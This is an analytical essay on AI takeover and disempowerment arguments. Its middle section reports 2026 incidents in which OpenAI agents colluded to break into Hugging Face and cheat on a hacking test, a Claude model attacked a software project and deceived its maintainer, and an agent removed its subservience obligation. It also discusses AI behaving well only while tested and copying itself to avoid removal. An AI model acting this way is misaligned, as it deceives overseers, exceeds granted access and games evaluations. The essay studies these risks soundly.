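*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* answers that the situations before and after AI could take over are different but may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. An American toaster would overheat on Australian mains, however, so the answer depends on which differences matter. Unlike a toaster, an AI might also behave well in testing in order to be deployed. MIRI's reply applies only to an AI that knows the difference between a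 test and real use and has a reason to act on it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) accordingly lists that awareness as a separate precondition of the argument. Cooperative training could still work if it shaped the AI's goals before the AI could hide them.

### Rivals and trading partners

If there were many powerful AI systems with different goals, each would have reason to stop the others from taking over. This could protect people if some of the systems were on their side or if none could take over. But AI systems able to restrain one another could also make agreements with one another, and they would have no obvious reason to include people. Systems from the same developer may also share the same flaws, which would make them worse at restraining each other.

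Trade raises a similar difficulty for the argument. As Bales observed, AI would have reason to use force only where it works better than trade, and people could still have something to sell even if AI were better at everything. MIRI replies that after the car was invented, people replaced horses rather than continuing to trade with them. Many horses were turned into glue, and a horse's fate depended on whether anyone was fond of it.

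People, unlike horses, can retaliate, own property and hire lawyers, which makes the comparison less decisive. These protections might make people hard to conquer for a long time, but each one weakens as the gap in ability between people and AI grows. An AI that expected to become stronger could also trade now and attack later.

Carlsmith considers a compromise in which people fail to remove a misaligned AI but confine it to some region or activity. He doubts it would last, because an AI with long-term goals that had already taken some power would have reason to take more, and would keep getting chances as long as it remained in the world.

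A powerful AI might also just ignore people. Bales pointed out that it could still take resources that people need, and MIRI compares people in that position to the crabgrass on a building site.

### Whether an attempt would succeed

MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people. Each week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make shopping a hundred times faster, but expects them to find ways to need fewer experiments.

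Kaveh (2026), a physicist, argues in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that this reasoning treats the physical world like a game of chess. In chess, you can be sure that a much better player will beat you without knowing how. In the physical world, someone has to move enormous quantities of material to build a civilisation of machines and to prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. Kaveh accepts that machines may surpass the best people, but objects that writers on extinction devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs to how the killing would happen.

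His objection is strongest against the claim that AI would cause human extinction within a few years. A takeover that left people alive might require much less. A government that already relied on an AI to run its payments, communications and army would have given the AI most of what it needed to take over.

Whether people could reverse a partial takeover depends on how they respond to early failures. Carlsmith thought a trillion-dollar disaster might not happen, partly because he expected a good number of "warning shots" first. Some warning shots have occurred in the five years since.

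### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary under the same title that the agents worked together for days to get their cheating accepted on a test of hacking ability.

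In a similar incident that month, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute reports no resulting harm in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026.

These cases are good evidence that AI can pursue goals its developers did not intend. Carlsmith distinguishes this behaviour from incompetence, just as an employee who steals money differs from one who gives a bad presentation, and the agents at OpenAI were competent. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI considered the episode a failure of alignment as much as of security. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that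 METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major developers.

The evidence about power is more mixed. The agents broke in to get a better result on a test, and Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes them as pursuing that objective far beyond what researchers had intended. So even a narrow goal can lead AI to take access that nobody has given it, as the argument predicts. But these accounts don't show that the agents had any goal beyond the test, and an agent that cheats to raise its score may not seek power over people. METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents, which would help to settle whether the agents involved had wider goals.

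When the UK institute replayed its test, it told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attack, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Teaching a model to recognise harm is therefore not enough to stop it from causing harm. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. They may have behaved better because their training had improved or because they suspected they were being tested.

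The summer's events offer little support for the expectation that AI systems will police one another. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* mentions some well-behaved agents, but hundreds of others cooperated without being instructed to. However, these agents all belonged to one company and were working on the same kind of test. Rival agents with conflicting goals might have cooperated less.

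People regained control, and the damage was far below a trillion dollars, so the incidents do not support the claim that a takeover would succeed or be permanent. But they weaken the hope that early warnings will prompt early correction. OpenAI missed several signs in the weeks before the attack (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). It has since begun publishing such cases under a new framework. In one of the first six, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). In October OpenAI disclosed four more, two of which it rated "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

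### Telling a loyal AI from a patient one

The hospital doctor's assistant gives excellent advice and lets her overrule it, but an AI waiting for a chance to seize power would do the same. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment because open defiance was not yet worth the risk. The risk could become worth taking if, for example, other AI systems caused enough disruption to make resistance easier.

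How much a good record proves depends on how well such an AI could hide its intentions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the removable steward is waiting for an opportunity to seize power. If it can hide this perfectly, thirty years of faultless service leave the probability at 5%, because a loyal steward would have the same record. If a disloyal steward had a 10% chance of being detected each year, it would get through thirty years undetected only about 4% of the time, so the same record would reduce the probability to about 0.2%.

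MIRI puts little weight on tests because it assumes that an AI would hide its intentions almost perfectly. Present AI falls far short of that. The agents that left 70,000 messages and files for investigators to read were not hiding their activity carefully, although OpenAI still overlooked the early signs. The record of today's AI is therefore some evidence, but a similar record from a more capable system would be weaker evidence.

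Limits on what an AI can do are easier to check than its intentions. An assistant that can only read scans and write recommendations has no means of taking over the hospital, whatever its goals. The removable steward has far more means of taking over, because it handles the taxes, the pensions and the hospital schedules. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has made so many copies of itself that people could get rid of it only by some extreme step, such as shutting down the internet. If the steward had done this in secret, the voters would still have the legal right to dismiss it and would still believe they could, but they would already be living under the irremovable steward.

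They could dismiss the steward for a week every year as a drill and have officials do its work. This would be a useful test of whether the officials were still competent, but it would not show whether the steward would leave for good, because a steward that meant to stay would have every reason to cooperate.

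## The argument that people would lose influence without a seizure

People could also lose the power to dismiss the steward even if the steward never tries to stay. Suppose its work gets cheaper and better every year. Officials stop practising the job, companies stop hiring people, and the state comes to depend on taxes from AI rather than from wages. Each decision makes sense at the time, but after thirty years voters have nobody who can replace the steward, and they can no longer put pressure on the government by withholding something it needs.

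Gradual disempowerment is this kind of loss: human influence disappears through the step-by-step replacement of people, and nobody seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could end in an existential catastrophe even if AI never improves suddenly and never schemes against anyone. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
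2. Two things keep them doing so. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on people's work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
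5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may end up unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Kulveit and colleagues think that a government's dependence on people may do more than elections to keep it decent. They say this is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without that dependence. For the same reason, nobody has direct evidence of what such a society would be like.

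### How each system could drift

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers receive about 60% of national income. The economy is mostly people making things for other people. Farmers, shippers and baristas are paid to supply a customer's coffee, and she pays for it with her own wages. If AI does the work, the money stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers used to buy.

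Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this loss of influence. A company whose managers approve every decision will lose to one that lets its AI act at once. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions when they hire people, but few such costs when they use AI. The expectation of automation adds to the pressure to automate. A student who thinks machines will soon do all translation has little reason to learn it, which leaves employers with fewer good translators and another reason to use machines.

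People might still grow richer, living on dividends or state payments, while most of what the economy produces goes to AI operations that serve no human purpose. In a worse version, AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

Culture has a different safeguard. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. AI that can create, spread and respond to ideas would remove that safeguard, because an ideology could then flourish without living followers.

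The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later produce the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI to another without anyone planning it. But people spread Sydney because they found it interesting, so its spread still depended on human taste.

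*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes on the Alignment Forum, makes a related objection. As long as people have most of the money, they decide which culture sells, even if AI produces all of it. People exploited by AI will also visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing. The notes concede that this might not be enough. The objection also assumes that people can see the harm in time and trace it to its cause.

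States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated forces would remove both risks. Officials and judges also use discretion when they apply the law, whereas AI might write laws too complex for citizens to use without its help.

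### A state that no longer needs its workers

A hypothetical country illustrates how a change in the tax base affects bargaining power. It produces $100 billion a year, of which workers earn $60 billion and owners $40 billion, and the state taxes both at 30%. AI then raises output tenfold while total wages stay the same. Both before and after this change, a tenth of the workers strike for a year to win a one-time benefit that would cost the state $2 billion.

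| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Wages | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| Tax revenue | $30 billion | $300 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 6% |
| Revenue lost through the strike | $3 billion (10%) | $1.8 billion (0.6%) |

Before AI, the strike stops a tenth of all production, so the state loses a tenth of its taxes on profits as well as on wages. Granting the benefit is cheaper than sitting out the strike. With AI, production continues during the strike, and the state loses only the tax on the strikers' wages, which is less than the benefit would cost. The workers have lost most of their leverage even though nobody has become poorer.

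The state also has less reason to invest in people. Suppose it spends $5 billion on training that raises wages by $20 billion. It gets $6 billion back in tax, so the training pays for itself. If cheap computing later holds wages down and the same training raises them by only $5 billion, the state gets back $1.5 billion, a net loss of $3.5 billion.

The figures also support a more hopeful reading. The benefit would take almost 7% of the state's revenue before AI and less than 1% afterwards, so a generous government could easily afford it. Voters might also get it without striking, by electing a different government. Still, the example shows that people would have to rely much more on elections and goodwill.

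The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, broadly endorses the argument but doubts that taxes matter so much. He recalls Mitt Romney's remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax but could still vote. He thinks governments listen to people because of what they might do if ignored, such as strike, rebel or stop working. AI would weaken those threats too, so the argument can hold without the link between taxes and votes.

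### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. The rulers of a rentier state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. If oil money has made governments less answerable to their citizens, AI profits might do the same.

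Political scientists disagree about whether oil wealth hinders democracy. Many studies found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democracies. According to Andersen and Ross, sceptics object that these studies may confuse cause and effect or miss other differences between countries. For example, a dictatorship might pump more oil because it cannot raise money in other ways.

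In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) tried to avoid this problem by following changes within each country between 1800 and 2006. They found no evidence of a resource curse. In a 2008 draft, they had reported that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, nevertheless considers the evidence robust that one resource, petroleum, makes authoritarian regimes last longer. The effect seems to appear only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect far more of the revenue. That could explain why an average over two centuries shows little effect. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, still calls the evidence robust after hundreds of studies.

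Even if oil helps dictators stay in power, as Ross argues, it may not turn democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. The comparison is therefore better evidence about countries that are already authoritarian than about the voters under the removable steward. But it could understate the danger, because oil states, like every other country so far, still need people to serve as soldiers, police and clerks.

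### How one drift speeds up the others

The three systems influence one another, which could correct problems or make them worse. A government can tax AI companies, and voters can punish a government that neglects them. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence spreads through the same connections. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. AI companies could likewise spend their profits on lobbying against limits and making AI popular, and the weaker limits would increase their profits.

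Correcting one loss of influence can also cause another. If the state replaces lost wages with a basic income, people can still buy what they need, but they rely on a state that has less need of them. If it also regulates AI-made media to protect them, it gains power over what they hear about the government. Giving citizens more direct control of the state would help limit its power over them, but would leave policy more exposed to any influence AI had on public opinion.

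Duvenaud also expects basic income to make politics harsher. When people earn their own living, one person can gain without anyone else losing. If everyone is paid from the same fixed budget, a larger payment to one group means less for another, and he compares the citizens to baby birds cheeping for the same food. He also thinks that if 30% or 40% of people had nothing to do but protest, governments would restrict protest to avoid collapse. He concedes that the budget might not be fixed. It would not be fixed in the invented country, where revenue grows tenfold.

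### Why obedient AI would not be enough

People could lose influence this way even if every AI obeyed its user. Zvi imagines a world where every person, company and government has a superintelligence that follows its user's wishes. A company's owner tells hers to keep the company in business. The AI does this best if she doesn't delay its decisions by checking them, so she either stops checking or loses to a competitor who already has. The AIs together produce a world that no user asked for, even though each one followed its instructions.

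Much AI would also serve organisations rather than individuals. In the LessWrong discussion *gradual disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors imagines a government that installs a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want its instructions to favour world peace and others want domestic interests to come first. Factions keep editing the instructions, and the AI, which might be following them perfectly, ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently sidelined.

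### Whether some people would stay in charge

Many critics accept that most people could lose influence this way but doubt that everyone would. According to *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, if wages vanish, all income goes to whoever owns the AI, and by default the owners are human. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax away more than half of it. Perhaps dozens of people run the leading states and AI companies, and truthful AI could warn them that they were about to lose control. The notes include a guess that, if AI did what people intended, the disempowerment of all humans would be a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

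Ryan Greenblatt argued in the LessWrong discussion that leaders would not even have to cooperate, because each shareholder and board member wants to keep their power and so has a selfish reason to ask an AI whether a new arrangement threatens it. One reply was that organisations that pause for human judgement will fail, because an AI could simulate a whole meeting in seconds. Greenblatt answered that leaders could let AI run things day to day and still ask it for advice about their own position.

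The paper's defenders also think leaders have less freedom than this assumes. A prime minister or chief executive gets status and money for serving an institution, and may lose the job by putting anything else first. Duvenaud points to English aristocrats, who had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the wealth it created. But that wealth went to other people, so the example shows one group of owners losing to another rather than all owners losing to machines.

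The critics have the better argument on this point, provided that AI obeys its owners. But the outcome they expect is a world run by those owners, which is little comfort to everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that people with a monopoly on obedient AI could use it to take control of humanity, perhaps by manipulating populations into accepting them as leaders.

Welfare states give some reason to expect a better outcome, since governments already support many people who will never work again. But pensioners vote, and so do workers who expect to draw pensions themselves, so a government that abandoned pensioners would also anger workers it still needs. No welfare state has yet had to support a population in which hardly anyone works.

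The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Zvi, asks when humans were ever in control. Cowen says an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite against one person. He expects checks and balances to persist because AI systems in different countries are unlikely to collude. Zvi replies that the argument that people would lose influence does not involve collusion. He says people were never jointly in charge, but those in power needed their cooperation, so institutions that failed people badly enough broke down. He adds that checks and balances among humans have not given monkeys what they want.

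### From lost influence to catastrophe

The last of the six steps is the least developed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many kinds of disempowerment Bales describes could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that many reasonable acts of delegation could together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions, but weaker institutions alone would not meet their test for permanent disempowerment.

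Duvenaud has described how people might go from comfort to ruin. In his scenario, a family lives in luxury on one acre while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually land or energy becomes scarce, and keeping the acre for a few humans starts to look selfish when it could support millions of digital minds that seem more deserving. He calls this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story and admits that people might go on collecting a small rent forever. He puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, but that figure covers more than this route, because he also expects alignment failures or a faster takeover to interrupt the gradual process.

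One commenter on LessWrong asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, in which people end up starving while AI colonises the stars. The commenter asked why, if a government spent everything on golden statues of AI gods, no politician would win by promising food instead.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* tries to supply such a story for the paper. About twenty companies and several rival blocs compete, and people gradually come to accept AI that gives them a little value and diverts more than 99% of what it produces to its own ends. Those who object invest less in AI and lose ground. Leaders do not stop the process because their own lives are not at risk and, given their ideologies, they do not believe anything is being lost. The story is coherent, but the AI in it no longer does what people want, so it does not show that obedient AI would have the same result. The notes also question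 whether handing decisions to well-behaved AI would be bad at all.

### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would lose influence so smoothly. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the driver of events and include only feedback that makes matters worse. On his reading, nothing slows the process in their account because people hardly interpret what is happening to them or organise against it.

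History suggests that people would do both. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or freedom to it.

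Personal feelings could deepen the division. Jedlička cites a 2026 study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for security when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such machines might defend them. But an AI that acts like a guardian could also provoke what psychologists call "reactance", an urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat.

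He also rejects the idea that disempowerment would be uniform across the world. The European Union's worker protections might soften the effects of job losses, while China's government could control both the technology and what people hear about it. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection when they warn that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that do not. The pressure to keep up could reduce the differences between countries, but it is unknown how quickly.

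Jedlička's own proposal is the "social singularity", an abrupt social change caused by the expectation of very advanced AI rather than by its arrival. If enough people believe that machines are about to displace them, they may force governments to stop or redirect the technology, and the predicted displacement would then not happen.

Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt only briefly. They expect AI-run surveillance and policing to predict unrest and shut it down. Jedlička's examples do not rule this out. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, even when employers still needed workers. The screenwriters could bargain because studios needed scripts. This kind of resistance relies on employers depending on workers, and AI would remove that dependence. It therefore has the best chance in the early period before the technology is fully capable, which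 is about when a social singularity would come.

The critique is a good reason to doubt that influence would fade quietly or at the same rate everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep their influence. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual path for years before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He offers his mechanisms to widen the range of scenarios, not as a complete predictive model.

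### Testing the remedies

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that people could deal with a slow problem as it emerges, with AI to help them. But if they waited until their loss of influence was obvious, they would have less to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues want work to begin now, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring human influence first. Governments could track AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Zvi Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do after finding a problem. The figures would not change what companies and states gain by replacing people, but they could help people notice the problem while strikes and votes still had force. They would be hard to interpret, since nobody knows when lost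 influence becomes impossible to recover. A falling wage share could mean that people were losing power, or that they were retiring early because they had good investment income.

Broad ownership of capital would change people's position more. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes one scheme in which the state taxes AI and gives everyone money that they must invest. They can spend the returns but never the principal. A citizen with $200,000 invested at 5% would receive $10,000 a year without parliament having to approve it each time. She would still need courts to uphold her claim and a parliament that did not repeal the scheme. Small shareholders also have little say in what companies do, so the scheme would protect people's incomes better than their influence.

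Reserving certain offices for people would preserve their ability to refuse. If only human soldiers and police could use force against citizens, for example, a government would still need their cooperation to crush a protest. But a country that kept people involved in every military decision might lose to a faster enemy. Zvi adds that human overseers may approve whatever the AI proposes if they know it decides better and expect to lose their jobs for arguing. This remedy is therefore most promising where delay does little harm and the officeholder is hard to dismiss, as with many judges.

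AI representatives could deal with the complexity. A citizen who cannot follow a 4,000-page bill might have an AI that reads it and argues for her interests. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. But even a brilliant AI representative can do little for someone who has no vote, no enforceable rights and nothing to offer, and governments and companies would have more powerful AI on their side. Representatives would also struggle to stop competitors from racing to cut back on oversight if only some people listened to them. One LessWrong commenter observed that a treaty to prevent such a race would fail if half of the decision-makers refused to let their AI negotiate it.

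Limits on AI's role in politics would target the way wealth and government influence reinforce each other. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI's ownership of assets and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is sceptical of keeping people in every role, but it also opposes companies without human owners that could make profits and lobby the state. Zvi expects AI systems to get around such rules by finding people to act for them. A company with human owners could also spend its AI profits on lobbying, as tobacco companies did with their profits, so the limits would have to cover political spending as well as AI.

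Every limit on AI reduces what AI could produce, and the larger the reduction, the stronger the incentive to evade the limit. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and to work only if countries adopt them together. Governments are most likely to agree to joint limits while they still need the citizens who are asking for them.

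## Domination: living under power that cannot be checked

Residents under the irremovable AI steward live comfortably, and it has never mistreated them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what might happen once people lose their influence. Republican philosophers, whose tradition goes back to ancient Rome, object to the residents' position even if no harm ever comes of it.

### The kindly master

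The standard example of domination in republican political theory is a slave whose kindly master never gives him an order, so he chooses his own work, friends and hours. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher, defined "negative" liberty as being able to "act unobstructed by others", and nobody obstructs this slave. Republicans still call him unfree, because he can do as he likes only while his master allows it. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) also mentions someone who heaps praise on a bad-tempered partner to avoid an outburst. The partner has not interfered, but the other person already behaves differently because of what the partner might do.

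Philip Pettit, the leading modern republican, held in 1997 that one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect certain choices that the other party is in a position to make.

According to Pettit (2026) in *Domination and Subordination*, interference can mean removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. He gives the example of an employer who could fire staff for speaking out about the government. Even if the employer lets them speak freely at election time, they are still speaking with the employer's permission.

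Pettit originally called power "arbitrary" when nothing forces the powerful party to respect people's interests as they themselves judge them. But "arbitrary" also describes power used without good reason, and a wise ruler would never use power that way. Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains. Under this definition, interference dominates a person if she does not control it, however good the reasons for it.

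It is possible to interfere with people without dominating them. A friend who locks up a heavy drinker's whisky at the drinker's request, and returns the key when the drinker asks, interferes with him but does not dominate him. Both stewards interfere with residents by taxing them. Pettit could accept the removable steward's taxes if voters control that steward, but the irremovable steward would dominate its residents even if it abolished taxes.

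Pettit objects most to power over the "basic liberties", the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. People are free if the law protects these choices well enough for them to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. This standard, which Pettit calls the eyeball test, does not require complete protection.

### Sparrow's argument against friendly AI

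In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said of future computers: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's account to argue that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. A reply in the same journal, Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument as numbered premises. Slightly rearranged, it runs:

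1. People should want to be free.
2. Domination makes people unfree, so they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them, even if it never does so.
4. A superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily, even if it were friendly.
5. A friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate people and make them unfree.
6. People should therefore not want one to exist.

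The fourth premise is the least obvious, since a friendly AI might act only in people's interests. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because his subjects could not resist him if he changed course. He thinks people would still be unfree if the AI asked them what they wanted and carried it out, as a civil service does, because power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify what it does, and unconvinced citizens must be able to stop it, if necessary by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that a superintelligent AI could defeat any such attempt, so it would listen to people only as long as it chose to.

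Sparrow concludes that people have strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. He accepts that people might in some circumstances have to agree to become AI's pets, but he sees that prospect as a threat.

### Luck's reply

Luck tests the third and fourth premises by putting God in place of the AI. God could interfere in anyone's life, nobody could overthrow God, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. If the argument works against a friendly AI, people should also hope that God does not exist. Luck finds no difference between the two that would make the argument apply to the AI but not to God, so anyone who would welcome God's existence has to reject one of the premises.

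This argument does not apply to readers who would not welcome God's power over them. Those who would welcome it can still point out that, on the definition Luck uses, God's goodness follows from being all-knowing and perfectly free, while an AI would be good only if its engineers had succeeded in making it so.

Luck then attacks the first premise directly. He imagines that luxury has corrupted humanity, which now plans to strike first at every alien civilisation that might threaten it. If its superintelligence cannot act against human interests, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. If the superintelligence can act against those interests, it stops the attack. Luck prefers the second future, even though the AI dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want only "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have under a ruler that interferes only when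 it is right to do so.

A republican can answer that the aliens have a claim to freedom too, so concern about domination already counts against the first future. The story is still a problem for republicans, because people who controlled the AI would have used it to launch the attack. But the story assumes that the AI judges correctly. Luck is not confident that a real superintelligence would, and if it judged wrongly, people who found out could not remove it.

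Luck takes a more ordinary case from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive children of good care and intimacy. He accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Parents' power also shrinks as their children grow up, while the irremovable steward's power would not.

Luck's reply therefore leaves most of the argument unrefuted. A friendly superintelligence would still dominate people, but that would be a harm to weigh against the harms the superintelligence prevented.

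### Whether a machine can dominate anyone

Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate. A storm can ruin a farmer, but it does not dominate him, because it has no will. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues on this basis that replacing officials with machines can make people freer. A police officer who may search anyone he reasonably suspects has some discretion, so the people he stops depend on his will. A red-light camera has no will, so drivers have no reason to seek its favor.

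One objection is that a machine may carry out the will of whoever set it up. Sparks and Jayaram agree that this happens when a bank's lending algorithm simply serves the bankers. They think automation reduces domination if the people's representatives introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it uses only factors that everyone can accept. The irremovable steward might not meet the first two conditions.

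Their argument also applies better to cameras than to superintelligence. In a footnote about whether people can sensibly blame a machine, they set aside very advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will". Pettit counts a system as an agent if it uses its representations of its circumstances to achieve a goal reliably as they vary. Consciousness is not part of this standard, and a steward that kept hospitals running through epidemics and power cuts would probably meet it. Pettit adds that a dominator must know it has the power to interfere, and a superintelligence presumably would.

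Some philosophers think there can be domination without a dominator. Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower a man or a woman, but the authorities would punish him only for attacking a man. In her view, women are dominated by their lower standing, which remains after the mugger leaves. By this account, an AI steward with no will of its own could still run a system of domination if its rules gave some residents lower standing than others.

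Niko Kolodny, Pettit's main critic, objects to subordination rather than domination. He understands subordination as ranking below another person, and only human beings can be someone's superior in this sense. Residents therefore have no such complaint against an AI steward, but people living under the owners would. Pettit replies that subordination is too easy to remedy. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. If he were entirely kind and regretted having this power, Kolodny's complaint would disappear, but Nora would still depend on his goodwill, just as people living under kind and regretful owners would depend on theirs.

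If an AI is enough of an agent to dominate people, people might also dominate the AI. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that a veto that humans can use at any time and for any reason is the kind of discretion republican theorists condemn. This would be an objection to the removable steward if an AI had a claim to freedom. Pettit avoids the problem by assuming that domination matters only when its victims are natural persons, but he does not show why an AI could never have such a claim.

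### An AI that could never want to do harm

Sparrow distinguishes an AI that will never want to harm people from one designed so that it cannot want to. He thinks the first dominates people because it could still harm them if it wanted to, and that only the second would leave them free. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit thinks an inner restraint reduces domination only if it is disabling, like a deep-seated neurosis.

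Sparrow doubts that a machine with such fixed limits would be a genuine agent. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Luck is right, but engineers might still be unable to build such limits into a superintelligence or to verify that they were permanent.

Even a perfect limit on harm might not prevent domination, because domination concerns interference. An AI that could never do what it considered harmful might still ban mountaineering because climbers die, and climbers who thought the risk worth taking could not overrule it. They would be free only if the AI could not override their decisions about their own lives, and such a limit is hard to specify because people's decisions conflict. Sparrow adds that permanently fixing an AI's motives increases the danger that its idea of people's interests will drift away from their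 own.

### Checking a far more capable party

The law usually keeps strong people from dominating weaker ones. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that it could restrain a superintelligence in the same way. He compares a superintelligence with a central bank, whose officials know more about money than the legislators who oversee them. With help from staff economists, legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may hold. But they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge the bank's work, so an AI far beyond the overseers' understanding would weaken all the checks at once.

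An AI might accept correction because it valued doing so, but Rost thinks this only restates the problem of giving it the right values. Its design might make escape impossible, though nobody has demonstrated such a design for a superintelligence. It might also decide for itself that it would govern better if it kept people's trust. A republican would have to count the first and third reasons as goodwill, and people who rely on an AI's goodwill are in the same position as the slave of a kindly master.

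The Romans gave Cincinnatus extraordinary power as dictator in 458 BC, and he resigned within about two weeks, once the crisis was over. But his term was also limited to six months, and he lived among people who could punish him for ignoring that limit.

Another republican, Frank Lovett, argues that public and reliably enforced rules reduce domination even if the powerful write them, because everyone else then knows what to expect. Published rules would help residents under the irremovable steward plan their lives. But if only the steward can enforce the rules, it can also suspend them.

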